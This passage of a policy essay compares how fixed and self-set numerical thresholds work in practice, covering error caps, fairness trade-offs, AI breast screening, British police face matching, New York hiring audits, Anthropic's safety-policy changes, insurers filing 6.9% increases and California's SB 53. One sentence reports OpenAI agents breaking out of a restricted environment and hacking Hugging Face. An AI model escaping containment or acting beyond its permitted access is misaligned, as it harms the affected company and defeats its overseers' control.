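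All of this assumes that deployers count the full cost of their mistakes. Suppose the clinic bears only $5 of the $50 cost of a missed case and its patients bear the rest. Setting A then costs the clinic $1,450 and setting B costs it $2,050, so it chooses A, even though A costs the clinic and its patients $6,150 more in total. In this case, a 10% cap on missed cases would force the clinic to choose B.

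The regulator could justify this cap without knowing exactly how much harm a missed case does, as long as it was confident that the harm was well over nine times that of an unnecessary test. But if it applied the same cap to the shop, the shop would lose more than the clinic's patients gained. A cap can be worthwhile when errors mainly harm people other than the deployer, provided it covers uses in which those errors do broadly similar amounts of harm.

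### Equal error rates for different groups

A regulator might also want a system to make mistakes at the same rate for every racial group. This can conflict with another reasonable demand, that a positive result should be equally reliable whichever group a person belongs to. The share of positive results that are correct is called the positive predictive value (PPV). Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out how it relates to the two error rates and the base rate *p*:

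false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a system has a predictive value of 0.8 and misses 20% of cases in each of two groups of 10,000 people.

| | Base rate of 10% | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 800 | 2,400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 600 |
| People without the condition | 9,000 | 7,000 |
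| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

Flags are equally reliable in both groups, but someone without the condition is nearly four times as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. The developer could lower that group's false positive rate to 2.2% while keeping its flags right 80% of the time, but the system would then miss 79% of the group's cases. If the system kept the 2.2% false positive rate and still missed only 20% of cases, its flags would be right 94% of the time in that group and 80% in the other.

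Better software can shrink this conflict but rarely removes it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities. They set three conditions: the probabilities are calibrated within each group, real cases receive the same average score in both groups, and so do non-cases. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can come close to holding only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judgments as well as algorithms.

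Both papers discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. In the data Chouldechova analysed, the false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the recorded reoffending rates were 51% and 39%. Chouldechova's figures imply that a high-risk rating was correct for about 62% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received one. ProPublica's critics could therefore call the tool fair because its high-risk ratings were about equally accurate for both groups, while ProPublica called it unfair because of the gap in false positive rates.

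How a score is used should help decide which standard matters more. Suppose a high-risk rating added 100 days to a sentence. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the COMPAS error rates would then add an average of 22 more days for Black defendants than for white defendants. That is a strong reason to care about false positives. If the rating instead led to an offer of help with housing or addiction, the same gap would be much less troubling, and missed cases might matter more. Chouldechova accepts that some uses justify balancing error rates, even though the same score would then mean different things for different groups.

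The insurance test is closer to calibration. A price is actuarially justified if it matches expected cost, even if customers who never claim pay more in one group than in another. In the earlier car insurance example, claim-free drivers in the protected group would pay more on average than other claim-free drivers because a larger share of them are in the expensive class, but the insurer would still pass.

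The insurance test is also weaker than calibration within groups, because it can miss a proxy that hides different costs within one class. An AI regulator that used the test should therefore check predictions against outcomes within each group as well as overall.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden's trial of AI in breast screening, known as MASAI, compared AI with existing practice instead of setting a fixed error rate. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10, and only scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists. About 90% of scans in that group therefore had one reader, and the measured saving in reading work was 44%.

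Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rate of false alarms was about 1.5% in both groups, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common with AI. That difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that AI prevents interval cancers. But the trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning whether the new method could be worse than the old one by more than a tolerable amount.

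The non-inferiority margin is how much worse a new method can be and still be acceptable, and researchers should choose it before seeing the results. Suppose ordinary screening leaves two interval cancers per 1,000 women and the margin is 20%. The new method passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of its rate to the ordinary rate is below 1.2, which corresponds to 2.4 cancers per 1,000. In a country with three interval cancers per 1,000, the same margin would put the limit at 3.6.

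A margin of this kind can be common to many programmes because the comparison adjusts to each one, while fixed rates fit them less well. In the German study described in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, clinics called back about 3.7% of women for more tests with AI and 3.8% without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives interim figures for Sweden of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. German screening would have failed a common limit of 3% with or without AI, even though clinics found more cancers with it. Denmark's ordinary screening, at 2.4%, would have failed a 2% limit on false positives, while its AI-assisted screening, at 1.6%, would have met it.

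The margin still requires a value judgment. In the illustration, it allows for the possibility of up to 40 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for less work for radiologists. A regulator also has to choose what to compare the AI with. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, found that the first radiologist to read a scan detected 63.7% of cancers, while two readers with a third to settle disagreements detected 73.9%. Software that detected 68% would catch more cancers than one radiologist but fewer than the system patients had. As with frontier models, the baseline should stay fixed so that small permitted losses do not build up.

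The Swedish cut-off would be a poor common standard. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of the same software gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the older version. A rule that sent only scans with a score of 10 to two radiologists would therefore have a different effect after a software update.

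### Face matching by British police

British police forces all use the same minimum similarity score when they search custody photographs for a suspect, and they have argued over it. The software compares a picture of the unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV, with about 19 million photographs taken of people in custody, and returns those that score above the minimum. Police call this minimum a threshold, but it is the same kind of cut-off as the one for sepsis alerts. The Home Office, the interior ministry, bought the software, and forces run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test.

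In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the facial recognition software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias but also lowered the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, December 2025). The Home Office and the council refused to say which cut-off was now in use.

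The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives error rates at several cut-offs. The laboratory tested the software with pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. The table shows how often the software found the right person when that person was in the database, and how often it returned somebody else when the person was not in it.

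| Cut-off | Right person found | Wrong match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The government says that the police setting found the right person in over 99% of searches. Based on the laboratory's results, that rate suggests a cut-off of about 0.8 or lower. At those cut-offs, at least one in ten of the laboratory's searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned somebody else.

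A rule based on the ratio between groups would be misleading here. At a threshold of 0.7, the rate of wrong matches is about four times as high for Black people as for white people. At 0.8 it is more than 100 times as high, yet Black people are much better off because their rate has fallen from 51% to 5.5%. The difference in percentage points, which falls from 39 to about 5, better shows how many more people in one group the software will wrongly match.

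Raising the cut-off also makes the software miss more true matches. At 0.9 there were no wrong matches in the test, but the software found the right person in 87% of searches for Black people, compared with 91% for white people and 98% for Asian people. Missed matches harm victims of crime, so the strictest cut-off is not necessarily the fairest. At 0.85 the figures for Black and white people were almost equal, at about 97%, and wrong matches were rare.

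The main uncertainty is how many of the leads that forces lost in 2024 were useful. If their pictures had been as clear as the laboratory's and the new cut-off no higher than 0.9, at most about 15% of searches could have involved someone in the database, and nearly three-quarters of the earlier potential matches would have shown only wrong faces. Police pictures are often much worse, so the higher cut-off probably removed some true matches as well. To show that the lower cut-off was worth its errors, forces needed to count both the true matches and the wrong faces that the higher one removed, but the complaints Wilding and Boffey describe were about the number of leads.

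The forces' position has some merit because a match is supposed to be only a lead, which trained staff check before anyone acts. The council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, although nobody knows how many people police had questioned by mistake. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026.

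An official inspection in November 2026 weakened the forces' defence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that some acted without enough further checks. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports the inspectors' finding that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. That is well above the 56% before the 2024 change, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same searches.

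Police use of face matching is therefore a good candidate for an outside cap. Police forces get the leads, while people who are wrongly matched suffer much of the harm from errors. The data protection regulator, the ICO, could not have challenged the cut-off in 2024 because it did not know about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier.

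Even within policing, one cut-off may not suit every search. Forces also use the software to identify missing or dead people. A wrong match in those searches may waste an hour of somebody's time, but in a robbery investigation it can send police to an innocent person's home. Regulators could set a much stricter cap for criminal investigations and still allow looser searches for missing people.

The government now plans a statutory code of practice and an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The government will also require independent tests for bias, and says a new algorithm without bias will be available to forces from 2027. The announcement does not include a maximum error rate, so whoever drafts the code will still have to decide whether to set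 one.

### Common numbers that can work

Regulators should not set a common match score for facial recognition. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores from different algorithms are not directly comparable. Computer Weekly reported that the laboratory found no significant differences between demographic groups at a cut-off of 0.6 in the software used by police in London and South Wales. The national database runs on different software, which produced wrong matches in a third of the relevant searches even at 0.7.

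An error rate is more informative than a score, but only if the test is the same. The national database is about 105 times the size of the laboratory's. If every extra photograph added the same independent chance of a wrong match, an error rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in the full database. A code that set a maximum error rate would therefore also have to specify the database size and picture quality.

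A common number can also make products easier to compare. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, the US standards institute NIST sets each algorithm's cut-off so that no more than 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the database return a wrong match. It then reports how often each algorithm misses people who are in the database. Buyers can see which algorithm misses fewer people and still use a different cut-off when they operate it.

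As a legal limit, 0.3% would need to apply to each group separately. At a setting of 0.85, the British software met it on average, with 0.2% wrong matches, but the rate for Black women was 1.2%. A limit for each group does not require equal rates across groups, so the conflict over base rates does not rule it out. It can still be hard to meet if one group's cases are much harder to tell apart, and a regulator would need to test enough people from each group. For very rare harms, it is also difficult to prove that the rate is below any limit.

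A minimum standard can also exclude products that are bad for everyone. Suppose a third system for the shop or the clinic had false positive and false negative rates of 25% each. Both settings in the earlier example have lower rates of both errors, so nobody should prefer the third system at the same price, however they weigh false alarms against missed cases. A regulator could reject it without deciding which error is worse. The minimum would have to depend on the task, since 25% might be the best achievable rate on a harder one.

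Calibration is the requirement that transfers best between uses, because it does not depend on the deployer's costs or on equal base rates. A regulator could require that, among people whom a system scores at 20%, the true rate of the predicted outcome in each large group lies between 18% and 22%. To estimate that rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, a deployer would need about 1,500 people with that score in each group, so small deployers would have to pool their data.

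But a system could satisfy the calibration rule and still be useless. If it gave every patient the average risk for their group, its probabilities would be calibrated, but it could not tell one patient in the group from another. The regulator would also need to set a minimum for how well the system separates real cases from the rest. Each deployer could then choose its own cut-off, unless other people bear most of the harm from its mistakes.

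## How firms behave under their own thresholds and under fixed ones

Firms can ignore or relax their own thresholds when these become inconvenient, and they can stay just below fixed ones without becoming any safer. No study seems to have followed similar firms under both arrangements, so the evidence comes from separate cases in hiring, frontier AI and insurance.

### New York City's hiring audits

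New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023 they have had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The audit compares groups' selection rates, much like the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio between them. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, unless another law prevents it.

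The city also leaves much of the test to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules do not specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for a company that built software for these audits.

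Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had students check 391 employers, and the students found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count, which found 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the 373 employers without a published audit had broken the law. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and one whose recruiters make the final choice may conclude that it does not. A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. The 18 employers that published audits would represent 45% compliance if 40 of the 391 employers had covered tools, but 9% if 200 did.

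Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good reason not to publish them, since a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a ratio of 0.6 in court. The study cannot separate these explanations, and the students may have missed audits that employers posted in obscure places.

The New York State Comptroller examined how New York City enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). This is good evidence that the city was missing problems, but the violations were only potential and the group of companies was small, so the findings are a poor basis for estimating the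 citywide rate.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. The Comptroller's newsletter, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. The city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations.

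### What AI developers published

At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI developers promised to set their own thresholds for severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the thresholds in these documents are capabilities, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon.

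The frameworks are hard to compare, as Anterola and colleagues found for cyberattacks, and a developer may struggle to apply even its own threshold. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

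Where it was unsure, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It also says its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Voluntary thresholds can therefore affect a company's own work and later law, although most of the evidence for the effect on a company's work comes from Anthropic itself.

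The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records in unusual detail how the company has handled its own thresholds over time.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and adapt on its own leads to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards | Looser |
| October 2024 | Anthropic can let six months of improvements to a model build up before a full reassessment, instead of three | Looser |
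| October 2024 | New threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research | Tighter |
| March 2025 | New threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states to develop weapons | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | No unconditional commitment to pause | Looser |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change in the same month that it first applied that security standard to a model. The company argued that insiders were not a large part of the threats it had in mind, because terrorists were more likely to misuse a model than to steal it. This may be correct, but no outside body had to agree. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting a trust that the company set up.

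Anthropic has also kept revising the policy since February, listing three more versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026. A regulator could hardly revise its rules that quickly, and a company needs to be able to respond when it learns something new about its models. But frequent revisions make it harder for outsiders to know which commitments will still apply when the next model is ready.

### Anthropic's decision on pausing

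Anthropic's original policy said that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

One reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. Another was that governments had moved slowly. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards. Its example was security against the most capable states, which a report from RAND, a research institute, describes as "currently not possible". It also argued that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

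The new policy makes delay depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. But neither commitment applies if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is also when a company would be under the most pressure to cut corners.

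Conditional promises could still work if every developer made them and could check the others. Suppose three companies each promise to pause if the other two have strong safeguards. If all three start with strong safeguards, each has a reason to keep them. But if one has weak safeguards, the other two are free to continue, and the company with weak safeguards can then cite that as a reason not to improve. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know which situation it is in.

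Other developers have given themselves similar discretion. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

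Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word with this decision, and that some therefore considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Supporters saw the decision as adding flexibility. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

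The critics have the stronger case on whether such promises can be trusted. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, so a commitment that ignored them was always going to be hard to keep. But its argument about rivals is also reasonable, and it supports an outside authority more than looser promises. Anthropic concludes in its own policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

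### Why insurers ask for 6.9%

Under California's Proposition 103, large increases in insurance prices trigger public hearings. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Rethinking Prop 103's Approach to Insurance Regulation* puts the threshold at increases of more than 7% for personal policies, such as car and home insurance, and more than 15% for commercial ones. Smaller increases also need the insurance commissioner's approval, but don't require a hearing.

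Insurers have good reasons to avoid hearings. An administrative law judge oversees each hearing, and the insurer pays the reasonable fees of any consumer representative who makes a substantial contribution, according to the California Senate Insurance Committee's *2023 Proposition 103 Fact Sheet*. InsuranceNewsNet's *California agent group says state facing a P&C insurance rate crisis* reports that a group representing insurance agents said a case takes at least nine months. The agents wanted a faster process, so they had an interest in stressing the delay.

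Suppose an insurer collects $50 million a year and needs an 8% increase. If it asks for 6.9%, it gets $3.45 million more a year, starting at once. If it asks for 8%, it gets $4 million more a year but must wait nine months for a hearing, which costs it about $2.6 million. Even without legal fees, it would need nearly five years after the hearing to make up that loss. An insurer of the same size that needs 20% would need about five months. The trigger should therefore lead insurers that need slightly more than 7% to file just below it, and those that need much more to file well above it.

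The available examples fit this pattern. In 2002 State Farm, then California's largest home insurer, asked for a 6.9% increase one year after regulators had approved another of the same size, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Homeowner Insurers Request Hikes*. More than two decades later, E&E News' *Five insurers test California's new fire insurance rules* reported that Mercury, CSAA, USAA, Pacific Specialty and California Casualty had all filed for 6.9%. InsuranceNewsNet's *Despite recent rate hikes, California car insurance is 25% cheaper* reports that car insurers also often choose this figure to avoid hearings.

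S&P Global's *Root seeks 62.4% Calif. rate increase* reports that Root, a small car insurer, filed for a 62.4% rate increase in 2023 on about $8 million of annual premiums. Root would have needed eight successive increases of 6.9% to reach the same level.

These examples make it very likely that the trigger affects what insurers request, but they do not show how often. There seems to be no published study of the clustering. A researcher could count all the filings at each tenth of a percentage point and compare the number just below 7% with what the rest of the distribution would predict. A similar excess just below 15%, the trigger for commercial policies, would be hard to attribute to anything but the triggers.

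Even a large cluster would not show whether customers are worse off. An insurer that needs 9% but asks for 6.9% saves a customer with a $1,000 policy $21 a year, at least until the next increase. An insurer that needs only 5% but asks for 6.9% charges the same customer $19 extra if the commissioner doesn't notice. Insurers can also ask more than once, and three increases of 6.9% raise prices by 22% without any of them crossing the trigger.

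California has proposed rules that could weaken scrutiny of smaller rate increases. The state insurance department submitted them for approval in April 2026 and said they were meant to increase transparency and accountability when outside groups intervene, according to Willkie's *The California Department of Insurance Submits Its Final Proposal* (2026). The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected that the changes would prevent challenges to increases below 7%, so insurers could keep filing for 6.9% without meaningful public scrutiny (United Policyholders, *Consumer Watchdog claims new regulations from Commissioner Lara will silence consumer voice*). New York has moved in the opposite direction by requiring approval for every car insurance increase.

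### A compute threshold that models can pass under

California's SB 53 counts an AI model as a frontier model if its training used more than a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its original run and 2 × 10^25 in later training would therefore be covered.

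The compute threshold is a rough proxy for how capable, and therefore how dangerous, a model might be, rather than a measure of error or harm. Lawmakers can apply it before anyone has tested the model, and developers can easily count their own computing operations. But the proxy gets worse as developers learn to do more with the same computing power.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes training after the initial run, so it is broadly comparable with California's figure. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out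 that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

A developer with one model above the threshold remains subject to SB 53, so the law may still apply to Anthropic. But the duties that apply to each new frontier model would not cover a highly capable model below the threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid regulation. Unlike the insurers that file for 6.9%, it could have ended up below the threshold just by becoming more efficient.

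Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warned that a fixed compute threshold would stop matching the capability it was meant to capture. It cites a rule of thumb that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. On that basis, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, using half as many operations by May 2027 and a quarter as many by September 2028. Orrick notes that cheaper computing could also push more ordinary models above the threshold. The threshold could then cover too many weak models and miss some strong ones.

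SB 53's incident-reporting rules have a similar problem. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted an earlier, broader bill.

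California is considering stronger rules. Recommendations announced in November 2026 would have the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. They would also require independent testing, widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement gives no numerical thresholds.

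### Would a better measure help?

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each developer hold itself to common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower loss usually means a more capable model. A developer would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

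Kaplan welcomes shared measures but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which use an internal Anthropic index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
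|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have treated the three Claude models alike and ranked OpenAI's two models in the wrong order. The comparison is imperfect because the capability scores come from different test configurations, and it was made by a company that would be subject to any limit. But the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is large enough to make the general point convincing.

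Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which might make models less safe. This is the same kind of response as an insurer filing for 6.9%, but it could be more harmful. The insurer at least asks for a smaller increase, while the developer could take a riskier route to the capability that the limit was meant to delay.

### Who set the number, and what else went wrong

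The most direct reason Anthropic could retreat from its threshold was that it had set the threshold itself. A regulator could have kept the requirement for every developer in its jurisdiction, which would also have addressed much of the concern about rivals, but it would still have faced the same ambiguous biology tests. Regulators also abandon numerical thresholds, as the federal government is doing with the four-fifths rule, but they generally have to do so through a public process that others can contest.

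New York City's problem was mainly enforcement. A pass mark of 0.8 would not have made an employer audit a tool it considered exempt. It might have made things worse by giving an employer with a ratio of 0.75 another reason to decide that the law did not apply. The city could first require every large employer to declare whether it uses automated hiring tools, and check a random sample of those that say no. A pass mark would be more useful after that.

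Requests cluster at 6.9% because costs jump at 7%, and insurers would have the same incentive if they had chosen that trigger themselves. California could reduce the clustering by adding up each insurer's increases over three years, or by holding hearings on a random selection of smaller requests. It could also adjust the trigger for inflation. InsuranceNewsNet reports that vehicle maintenance and repair costs rose 10.2% in one year, when even an efficient car insurer might have needed an increase of more than 7%. But voters passed Proposition 103, so the legislature can amend it only by a two-thirds vote and only to further its purposes.

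SB 53 has a better process for revising its threshold. The state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. But the department can only advise the legislature, so an outdated threshold could remain in force even if the department repeatedly recommends changing it.

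Compute would remain a poor measure even if the threshold were updated. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring more of the efficient models within the law, but also many weaker ones. Kaplan would instead combine tests of a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems, and would give independent evaluators access to developers' internal work. Developers would find several tests harder to get around than one compute limit, although two evaluators might reasonably disagree about the same model.

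## How far insurance is a guide to AI

Insurance regulators have long dealt with experts who reach different conclusions about the same model. Their experience is relevant to AI because the two fields share some basic problems, but differences between the fields strengthen some arguments about thresholds and weaken others.

### What insurance and AI share

Insurers and AI deployers both judge people by what happened to others who resemble them. A 20-year-old driver's premium depends on how often other 20-year-olds crash, and a patient's sepsis score depends on how earlier patients with similar readings fared. In both fields, the firm usually knows its model and its customers better than the regulator does, and people disagree about which predictions are fair.

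*Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2023) argues that AI researchers can learn from the long debate over fairness in insurance. It likens cost-based pricing to calibration. Under the main alternative, solidarity, everyone contributes equally, which is closer to requiring that a system give every group the same spread of scores. The dispute over the COMPAS reoffending tool therefore partly repeated the insurance debate.

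Fröhlich and Williamson note that the large effect of smoking on lifespan was common knowledge by the 1960s, but life insurers did not widely charge smokers more until the 1980s. The delay had more to do with how socially acceptable smoking was than with the evidence.

Even on fairness, insurance is a limited guide to AI. *What is Fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a price can be free of proxy discrimination and still fail the most popular fairness tests in machine learning. In its simplest example, expected claims depend only on age, and an insurer's female customers are 35 on average while its male customers are 45. Men pay more on average, but sex adds nothing to the prediction once the insurer knows a customer's age. The paper also gives examples of prices that pass a group fairness test but discriminate directly. An AI regulator that borrowed a test for proxy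 discrimination from insurance could not assume that it covered other kinds of fairness.

### Counted claims and unreported harms

Insurers have unusually good data on losses because customers report them to get paid. Job applicants wrongly rejected by software are not paid to report it, and most would never find out about the error.

Insurers' records are less complete when the insurer itself causes the harm. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) describes a class action alleging that State Farm's use of AI to process claims led to discrimination against Black customers. The plaintiffs compared their experience with that of a white neighbour who had similar roof damage. An insurer's accounts show what it paid for each roof, but not necessarily how much effort each customer had to make to get the money.

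A harm threshold based on incomplete reports can penalise the wrong firm. Suppose one hospital's software causes 100 injuries a year and staff report 30 of them, while another's causes 50 and staff report 40. If the regulator allows 35 reported injuries a year, the first hospital passes and the second fails, even though the second's software causes half as many injuries.

Gaps in the data weaken the case for a central limit on harm, but they do little to support local limits, since firms have the same gaps and less reason to fill them. They mostly support having a regulator first decide what firms must count and then check their records. Cole and colleagues propose something similar for insurers, who would report their AI use in a supplement to the annual statements they already file. Missing data is less of a problem for error thresholds, because a hospital, for example, can compare its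 sepsis alerts with patients' later diagnoses.

### The rule of three

Complete reporting would still leave regulators with little evidence about rare harms. Suppose a system has a probability *p* of causing serious harm each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

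Under the "rule of three", if a system causes no harm in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate of harm is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A system that has caused no harm in 1,000 trials could therefore still cause it three times in every 1,000 uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without harm. If harm occurs once, the tester needs about 474,000 trials in total.

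Crashes are common, so car insurers rarely lack claims data. If only one policy in 100,000 led to a claim each year, an insurer would need about 108 million policies to reach the usual standard of 1,082 claims.

A hospital that used an AI system 1,000 times a month would take 25 years to complete 300,000 trials, but 700 such hospitals could do it in two weeks. They could combine their results only if they used the same version in similar conditions and counted harm in the same way. The rule of three therefore supports a common measure and test rather than letting each hospital judge rare harms alone, since no hospital could tell whether it had met its own threshold.

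A developer can run 300,000 automated tests much faster, but the tests may not be independent. If they are minor variations on 1,000 scenarios, and the system responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, they provide little more evidence than 1,000 tests would.

### Tests that do not predict use

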